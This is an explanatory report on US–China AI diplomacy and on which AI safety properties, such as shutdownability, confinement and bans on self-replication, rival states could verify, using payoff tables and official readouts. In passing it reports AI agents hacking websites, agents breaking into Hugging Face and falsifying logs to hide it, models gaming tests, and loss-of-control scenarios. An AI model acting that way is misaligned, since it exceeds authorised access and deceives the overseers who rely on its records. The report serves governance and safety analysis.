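# AI safety properties that rival states share an interest in confirming

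## Why would a state want to confirm that its rival's AI is safe?

Common-interest properties are features of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that a state wants its rival's systems to have and would accept for its own. Reliable shutdown is an example, because neither the United States nor China gains anything if the other's engineers can no longer switch off a system they built. Confirming such a property means getting evidence, beyond the other side's word, that the system has it. The two countries are the world's leading AI powers and compete openly over the technology, but in September 2026 their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

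### Models, weights, agents and data centres

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or code. Engineers shape its behaviour through a training process that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than by writing rules. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others publish them for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model.

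A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the term covers different systems from year to year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a team based mainly at Chinese institutions with foreign contributors, defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, also defines the frontier by capability. The two documents define agents in nearly the same way too, as AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. Developers train frontier models, and mostly run them, in data centres, which are large collections of networked, high-power computers. A data centre has a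 physical address and draws electricity, but the model weights stored in it are a file.

### How one country's failure reaches another

An AI agent with internet access can reach a foreign computer as easily as a domestic one. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to convince the other that such an intrusion was an accident. A state harmed by an escaped agent would therefore have to decide whether to retaliate as well as deal with the damage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that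 hidden cyberattacks had already compromised it.

If a model's weights were also copied to servers abroad and the model ran there, the government of the country that built it could not simply order those servers shut down. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Rendall and colleagues regard this as the new danger in an AI race, because the state that finished first could lose control along with everyone else. Its likelihood is disputed. The World Internet Conference ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and considers the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe poorly understood.

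A third party may also use a model to help build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An infectious agent would spread beyond the country whose company trained the model.

Whether these dangers justify checking a rival depends on how one models the competition. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. If neither state races to build it, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against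 0), so evidence about the rival's conduct does not affect a state's choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk of AI takeover, catastrophic misuse and preventive war, and that the winner bears those risks too. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. If they are right, a state's best course depends on what its rival is doing, so information about the rival is valuable. Even if racing is warranted, confirming a safety property has some value, because a state racing as fast as it can would still prefer its rival's systems to have a working off switch.

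How much a state should give up for confirmation is a separate question. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading and a following country to pause frontier development. In the model, cooperation is sustainable when the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret effort would reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement holds through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, and a pause is a much heavier commitment than a safety property. But the same condition plausibly applies to confirming one, with exposed secrets counted as a loss along with the cost of monitoring.

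### Believing, being told and having evidence

Suppose Beijing believes an American company can shut its models down. It may infer this from the company's motives, since the company has obvious reasons of its own to want a working off switch. It may have been told so, in a published policy or over a hotline. Or it may have evidence, meaning an observation that would probably have been different if the claim were false.

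Arms control has long relied on evidence that both sides can check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, experts developed equipment that distinguished missile types by their neutron signatures. Trained people on either side could check a reading against an objective standard. The paper finds no equivalent for AI that would detect harmful behaviour before it occurs. Research into models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could make credible commitments about its use of powerful AI, also lists as an open problem how to show another country that one's AI systems have stated properties.

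The contrast with missiles holds for a model's behaviour but is weaker for its hardware. Inspectors could in principle count the chips in a data centre, but they could not tell from the chips whether the model running on them would copy itself if it had the chance.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes assessment from verification. Assessment uncovers facts about a system, such as what data its developers trained it on. Verification confirms or refutes a specific claim, such as "this model was trained on this dataset". A state that only verifies need not learn anything beyond whether its rival's claim is true, so verification is more promising between states that keep secrets from each other.

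### What a government knows about its own companies

An honest declaration can still be false, because the government making it may not know the facts. Private companies build most frontier models, and officials depend heavily on what the companies find and choose to report. Bengio and colleagues write that even developers often struggle to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities, and that test scores do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, but most of this work remains voluntary.

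The World Internet Conference assessed government preparedness in 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the assessment could not cover classified arrangements, it may understate what the largest powers know. Even so, a state that cannot establish a safety property of its own AI has no evidence to show a rival, so a serious attempt to confirm that property between states would have to start with better domestic evidence.

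### Why rivals cooperate, and what they risk

Bucknall and colleagues give four reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technologies in the past.

Rival states cooperate on some risks because neither can manage them alone. China and the United States, for example, have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. The state that leads in a technology sometimes shares it because it benefits when its rival has it too. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Both sides feared an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Rivals also cooperate to reduce uncertainty. The Open Skies Treaty let its members make unarmed flights over one another's territory with certified sensors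 of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Rivals also cooperate to share costs, as the American and Russian space agencies did on the International Space Station.

Cost-sharing has little bearing on AI safety properties, but the other reasons apply fairly directly. The permissive action link is perhaps the closest parallel. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably keep an AI system from replicating or improving itself without human approval, provided that sharing them lowers the overall risk and discloses nothing sensitive.

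Bucknall and colleagues also name four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint research may advance AI capabilities everywhere, since some methods that make models safer, such as training on human feedback, also make them more useful. It may help a state's rival more than the state itself. It may expose secrets outside AI, since estimating the threat to a country's digital infrastructure requires knowing how that infrastructure works. And it gives a hostile partner chances to do harm. For example, a state that helped design a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and later use it to fake compliance. They propose developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

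Given these risks, they judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on research into verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluation of models. Evaluators look for techniques that get the best performance out of a model, and a rival can use those techniques immediately. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge also involve state secrets. These judgements rest on reasoning, not measurements, and they concern research rather than inspections. Designing an inspection method together reveals much less than letting the other side's inspectors use it in one's own data centre, where they might learn about the security systems as well as the chips.

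### The Beijing red lines and the five candidate properties

Many of the properties that rivals might want to confirm go back to a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western scientists, held the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. It produced a statement that binds no government. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

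IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines, behaviours or capabilities to forbid outright:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system may have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking: none should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
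- Assisting weapon development: none should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to work out designs for weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: none should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause heavy financial losses or comparable damage.
- Deception: none should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

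The signatories put the burden of proof on developers and asked governments to register large models and training runs to gain "visibility" into the most advanced AI within their borders. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a later meeting in Venice, calls for research into methods that would let states check safety claims made by developers and, potentially, by other states.

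Five properties are candidates for confirmation between rivals:

- Confinement means that a model's weights, its running copies and its actions stay within limits its developer has authorised.
- Shutdownability is the assurance that people can stop a system when they decide to, whether because the model complies or because they can cut off its hardware.
- A ban on autonomous replication would rule out AI systems that set up further running copies of themselves without human approval.
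- A ban on unsanctioned self-improvement would rule out AI systems that make themselves or a successor more capable without the approval of the people responsible for them.
- Denial of mass-casualty weapons to non-state actors means that no AI system helps a terrorist group, or anyone else acting for no government, to obtain one.

Two of these properties come from the first Beijing red line. The red line is stricter than either, because it requires human assistance as well as approval, so an AI system that did all the work after a person approved it would still cross the line. The Beijing red line on weapons refers to "actors", which includes states. The weapons property here is narrower, because neither nuclear power is likely to let the other examine what its own weapons laboratories do with AI. Confinement and shutdownability are not among the red lines, though the Beijing signatories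 wanted governments to hold "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and the Venice statement proposes automatic checks that shut a model down outside the setting its developers declared safe.

The candidates do not include power seeking, cyberattack or deception. Few would object to a ban on power seeking in principle, but the ban's scope depends on what "unduly" means. An agent that rents computing power or opens an account to finish its task has gained some power. No one has a measure that separates such ordinary resourcefulness from the accumulation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, in which a system gathers resources because they are useful for almost any goal.

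The main obstacle to including cyberattack is that states lack a shared interest in ruling it out. Company security analyses cited by Bengio and colleagues indicate that state-associated groups already use AI in cyber operations, and a government that values such tools is unlikely to promise to give them up, let alone invite inspection. The Beijing wording also refers to the resulting losses, which nobody can measure until an attack has happened. Omitting cyberattack is open to challenge, since the World Economic Forum (2025) includes breaking into computer systems among its examples of red lines. Confinement still covers part of the concern, because an agent that attacks a foreign network without authorisation has exceeded its limits, whatever its government thinks of hacking in general.

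Deception is the hardest of the three to leave out, because both governments have strong reason to want models that do not mislead their own regulators. But the Beijing signatories defined it by reference to the other red lines, so the definition means little until those are settled. Deception is also hard to test for, because a model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends produces the same record as an honest one. The same problem affects any behavioural evidence a state might offer for the other five properties.

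## What have the United States and China agreed on so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. None of these commitments gives either side a way to check the other's AI systems.

Each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, called a readout. When a point appears in both readouts, both governments have acknowledged it in writing. But several widely reported agreements rest on what one official said, usually on American television, and do not appear in the other government's published account.

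### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued separate readouts. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, no specific project and no new rules. The United States raised misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector.

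Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes this to mismatched delegations. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. The mismatch is probably only part of the explanation, because China's complaint about American restrictions was about policy, and sending more engineers would not have removed it.

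Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, which makes it the firmest limit on the use of AI that the two countries have acknowledged. They did not set out any way to check compliance. The commitment also has little to do with the five candidate properties, because it concerns what commanders may delegate to a machine, and a government could honour it even if one of its companies' models were running out of control on foreign servers.

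### Beijing, May 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. He added that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, according to a report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in the same interview he spoke of applying American best practices and values and then extending them to the world.

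On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo does not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Both sides have therefore confirmed the dialogue, but only the American side has said what it would cover. A protocol like the one Bessent described would also have to deal with open-weight models, which anyone, including terrorist groups, can download. Brookings lists how to treat such models among the issues the two governments need to settle for their dialogue to work.

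### Washington, September 2026

US and Chinese officials held their first AI session under the Trump administration shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the session took place during a round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry later described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using that mechanism gave the dialogue a regular schedule and senior officials, but it also made AI safety part of the same negotiations as tariffs, which makes the drift that Brookings observed in Geneva more likely.

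Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's news report *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Neither government's later text was as specific about the dangers.

The White House published the American account of the summit on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and they match almost line by line:

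| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
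| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is harmless as long as everyone treats the terms as synonyms, but it could matter in a treaty. Researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a party could argue that the treaty did not cover an accident with a less capable system.

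Neither passage defines an incident. According to Arab48, the American document also leaves open how the channel will work and which agencies will run it. The presidents emphasized different points. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as writing before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi, speaking at the White House, said that AI development must always remain under human control.

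### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent described the new dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". More than six weeks after the summit, he described the two countries as still setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

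The exchange of testing practices is the part of the speech most relevant to confirming safety properties. If each side knew how the other tested its models, it could judge how much confidence to place in a passed test. But exchanging methods would not give either side the other's results, and Bucknall and colleagues' warning about sharing evaluators' techniques with a rival also applies.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, a Xinhua report carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also contained a pledge of greater cooperation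 on AI. The United States had not yet released its own readout when that article appeared.

The next day Bessent was more specific in a CNBC interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that super intelligence makes. He then said that super intelligence should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the other two would apply only to large operations and might not cover the drone.

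According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. For now, the understanding rests on an American report of a conversation. Whether it would serve a shared safety interest or mainly limit one side's military power is a separate question.

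Trump made a broader claim on 20 November when he told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". He did not specify their content, a timetable or a method of negotiation, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Reports of the declaration that the two presidents signed in Shenzhen with Vladimir Putin of Russia did not mention AI either. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's subjects as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war.

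#### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether officials held the round of dialogue due in November. On 10 November Bessent still described the exchange of testing practices as a future event, and VOA reported that the round was likely to take place at or around the APEC summit. The presidents discussed AI at the summit, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor the later Reuters and VOA reports describe a separate session of officials. If the presidents' conversation was itself the promised exchange, it is known to have covered human control, unspecified guardrails and, according to Bessent, military decisions. Nothing published shows that they discussed testing methods or settled the details of the incident channel.

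As of early December 2026, their next opportunity is the Group of 20 (G20) summit of major economies, which Trump will host near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump expects to meet Xi there. AI may get little attention at the summit. The American hosts are narrowing the agenda to economic priorities, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), a Romanian report citing Reuters.

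### Which of the five properties have the governments named?

No official statement in this record names one of the five properties in so many words. Several come near:

| Candidate property | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Bessent named uncontrolled agents as a risk (September) | None specific; general references to AI safety risks |
| Shutdownability | None specific; human judgement "firmly in command" (November) | None specific; AI "always" under human control (September, November) |
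| No autonomous replication | None | None |
| No unsanctioned self-improvement | None | None |
| No help for non-state actors seeking mass-casualty weapons | Bessent named non-state access to models (May) and non-state cyberattacks (September) | None specific; general references to AI safety risks |

Shutdownability is the safety property best supported by what both governments have said. The phrase Xi repeats and the one Bessent used both seem to imply that people must be able to switch a system off, since a system that nobody can switch off is hardly under human control. However, an official could also call a system controlled because a person had approved its plan beforehand, even if nobody could interrupt it once it started. An agreement would have to specify which kind of control it required.

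Bessent's references to non-state actors only partly overlap with the weapons property. In May he was talking about who might obtain the models, which depends partly on how well companies guard their weights. His September remarks were about cyberattacks, which can do great damage without being weapons of mass destruction. An AFP explainer in The Straits Times lists help with building bioweapons among the two countries' shared concerns, but a journalist's summary doesn't bind either government.

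Official statements have not mentioned replication or self-improvement, even though the first of the Beijing red lines covers both. This doesn't necessarily mean that either government objects. Officials have mostly named dangers that a minister can explain in a sentence or that have already caused an incident.

### What an incident channel needs at home

A hotline is of little use if the officials using it do not know what has happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

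A company with a duty to report can report only what it knows. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company that trusted such logs would not know there was anything to report. The World Internet Conference also found that few countries have stable reporting arrangements.

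Experts do not agree on the threshold either. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Australian government health data portal that an OpenAI agent breached had been Chinese or American, the breach would have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it obliges a government to tell its rival about weaknesses in its own companies' controls. A high threshold may delay the call until after the damage is done. Liu Chong, a Chinese scholar, has argued against fixed thresholds.

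Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the country where the system came from may know first and can use the channel to warn the other. After an attack, the victim is more likely to know first and would use it to ask who was responsible. Sisson adds that both leaders should learn quickly of an incident involving nuclear command systems.

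In both cases the receiving state still has only the sender's word. If Washington told Beijing that a runaway agent had caused an intrusion, Beijing would want records of the agent's instructions, and those records might expose how the company builds and monitors its systems. Triolo says the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

### Why each side doubts the other

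Officials and commentators on both sides portray the other government as negotiating from weakness, which does not help the two reach an agreement. Bessent says that China is talking because the United States leads. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators say Washington sought AI talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has said that Chinese officials see proposed limits as a trap. Bessent's comments give them grounds for that suspicion. A country that believes it is behind has reason to fear that a limit will lock in the current ranking, especially when the leading country says openly that its lead makes talks possible and that its own values should set the standard.

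American export controls strengthen the suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Minh Phương (2026) reported in *Trung Quốc* that a few days earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for more cooperation on AI while criticising the tendency to stretch the idea of security too far.

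Beijing also does not want safety to become a reason to slow down. A statement of the Chinese position published by Fudan University compares development and security to the two wings of a bird, and commits China to a new stage of an "intelligent economy" by 2035. It quotes Xi's demand for human control at all times. On this view, control should accompany rapid growth in AI, so even officials who worry about the technology would resist a proposal that required China to pause.

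The American government has similar reservations. VOA reports that Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but also says people must watch it carefully. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither is eager to hold back. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University also regards a conversation about risks, and about what each country can do within its own system,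 as the most realistic goal for now. The two governments could have this conversation without opening their data centres to each other. It could establish whether they mean the same thing by "human control", which they would need to know before either could ask the other for evidence of it.

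## Which safety properties help both sides, and which limit one side's military power?

A promise to keep AI under human control may mean that an army's own systems will obey orders, which every commander wants anyway. It may also mean that the army will give up a weapon that works better without supervision. A rival has much more reason to doubt the second promise, because keeping it means losing a military advantage.

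Such promises differ in whether a state is harmed when its rival's system lacks the property, and in whether the state's own forces would ever want a system without it. If the rival's failure would not harm the state, the state has no reason to spend money or expose secrets to confirm the property. If it would, the kind of agreement that is possible depends on whether the state's own forces would never want a system without the property, would want one only if the rival had one too, or would want one even if the rival had none.

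### Three payoff tables

In each table below, states A and B separately decide whether to give their AI systems a certain property. The scores are invented, and higher is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the scores in their racing table deserves much weight, and that is also true of the scores here.

Take first an off switch that lets a company's engineers stop a commercial model.

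| | B has a working off switch | B has none |
|---|---|---|
| A has a working off switch | A 4, B 4 | A 3, B 1 |
| A has none | A 1, B 3 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better with an off switch whether B has one (4 against 1) or not (3 against 0), so nobody has to force A to keep its promise. A still cares about B's choice, because a runaway model in B lowers A's payoff by a point. A property with this pattern is self-enforcing, and evidence about the rival serves mainly as reassurance or early warning.

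Requiring a person to approve each step when an AI system helps build its successor slows development, so a state that does this alone falls behind its rivals.

| | B waits for approval | B does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| A waits for approval | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 3 |
| A does not wait | A 3, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Here A prefers to wait if B waits (4 points against 3) and to press on if B presses on (2 against 0). The property is reciprocal, so each side accepts it only if the other does. Evidence matters most in this case, because a modest gain in confidence can change A's decision. With these scores, A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B is waiting is above two in three. If A puts the chance at 60%, waiting averages 2.4 points and pressing on averages 2.6. At 70%, waiting averages 2.8 and pressing on averages 2.7.

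The last example is a ban on military cyber agents that spread from one computer to another without a person approving each copy.

| | B obeys the ban | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A obeys the ban | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A breaks it | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

The scores match those in the racing dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticise. Whatever B does, A does better by breaking the ban, although both would do better if both obeyed than if both broke it. Such a property is contested. Learning that B obeys does not give A a reason to obey, and may tempt it to cheat. Evidence helps only if each side expects the other to discover a violation and respond to it.

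### Where the five properties fall

The five candidate properties are mostly self-enforcing for commercial systems. For military systems the answer often depends on how an agreement words the property.

| Property | Commercial systems | Military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | Self-enforcing | Self-enforcing if the commander sets the limits; contested if the limits exclude foreign networks |
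| Shutdownability | Self-enforcing | Contested where an enemy could find and use the off switch |
| No autonomous replication | Self-enforcing | Contested if a person must approve each copy |
| No unsanctioned self-improvement | Reciprocal, because approval takes time | Reciprocal, and contested if one side expects a decisive lead |
| No help for non-state actors seeking mass-casualty weapons | Self-enforcing for governments, but costly for some developers | Self-enforcing, since the property leaves a state's own weapons work alone |

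A promise that agents will act only as authorised, or only with approval, hardly restricts a cyber command, because no command wants an agent that exceeds its orders. But the promise also doesn't protect the rival from attacks that the command authorises. An agreement to keep agents out of foreign networks would protect the rival better, but the command would have a strong motive to break it.

Neither government gains if a terrorist group makes a biological weapon, so each has reason to stop AI models from helping with one, whatever its rival does. But developers may gain customers and influence by publishing their models' weights, and a government that benefits from their success might accept restrictions on publication only if its rival did too.

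A treaty can serve several motives at once, so these categories do not determine what a negotiation will produce. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The treaty's creators and supporters pursued disarmament, stability and national advantage together. A government may likewise support a rule on shutdown both because it fears accidents and because it expects the rule to slow its rival.

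### When a state believes it is ahead

The off-switch table assumes that A cares only about its own score. Rivals usually also care about the gap between the two scores, which political scientists call a concern for relative gains. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits the strategist Thomas Schelling with the idea that negotiators must balance the shared benefits of cooperation against each side's wish for the best possible position.

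Adding rivalry to the off-switch table can change what A prefers. When B's off switch fails, A loses one point and B loses three. If A counts each point B gains as a loss to itself of more than a third of a point, it will prefer B's switch to fail, though it will still want its own to work. If A lost three points instead of one when B's switch failed, it would want B's switch to work unless it counted each point B gained as a loss of at least a full point. Rivalry can therefore destroy a shared interest in preventing small accidents much more easily than one in preventing very large accidents.

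Being ahead can also turn a reciprocal property into a contested one. Suppose A believes that its lead is large enough to become permanent, so that pressing on while B waits for approval is worth 5 points to A instead of 3. A will now press on regardless of what B does. B's preferences have not changed, but once B realises this, it will press on too, and both will score 2 instead of 4. One side's belief is enough to cause this, even if mistaken. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about the balance of power.

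The leading state also struggles to make its promises believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines a promise by the United States not to use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, and identifies two difficulties. Penalties that would deter a government today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or existing ones grow more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable. Both difficulties apply to contested properties, and to reciprocal ones if the lead is large. They matter less for an off switch, because a state that had won the AI race would still want to be able to stop its own systems.

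A state that believes it is behind may be the greater worry. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. Rendall and colleagues write that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. The leading state therefore has a selfish reason to help its rival with safety, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that it may refuse if it thinks cooperation would help the rival catch up.

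Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to overturn it and so do not share its interest in stability. This is a serious objection to agreements on contested properties, but a much weaker one to agreements on self-enforcing properties, because even a government that wants to overturn the international order wants to keep control of its own AI systems.

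### If everyone wants a property, why agree on it?

A critic could accept all this and conclude that agreements are unnecessary in the cases where they are possible, because both countries want working off switches and will build them without one.

But a state may want a safety property and still be unwilling to fall behind a rival to get it. Like several earlier authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing means being willing to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage. For example, engineers need time to test whether an off switch works on a model that may behave differently when tested, and a rival can release its own model in the meantime.

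Suppose a state loses 4 points in the race if it tests thoroughly and its rival does not. Its score in the off-switch table then falls from 3 to minus 1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by also skipping the tests. It will therefore test only if its rival does, which makes the property reciprocal. The property would become contested if a state could gain a lead worth more than 3 points by skipping the tests while its rival carried them out. In either case, both governments could sincerely want off switches and still end up with unreliable ones.

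Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one country's racing raises the chance that others will race too. A government that cannot see how carefully its rival tests may assume the worst and shorten its own tests, which gives the rival the same reason to hurry. Evidence that both sides are testing could interrupt this cycle, even if neither intended to cheat.

The critic is still partly right. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and through cooperation. A government can require its companies to adopt a safety measure that takes little time or money. An agreement helps most when a measure takes so much time or money that a state would hesitate to adopt it alone.

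### The precedent of permissive action links

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the nuclear weapon locks whose basic designs the Americans shared with the Soviets. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted, so the United States had a clear interest in the Soviet Union using such locks. The locks also left a weapon's explosive power unchanged. They came close to a self-enforcing property, and sharing the designs did not help the Soviet Union win a war.

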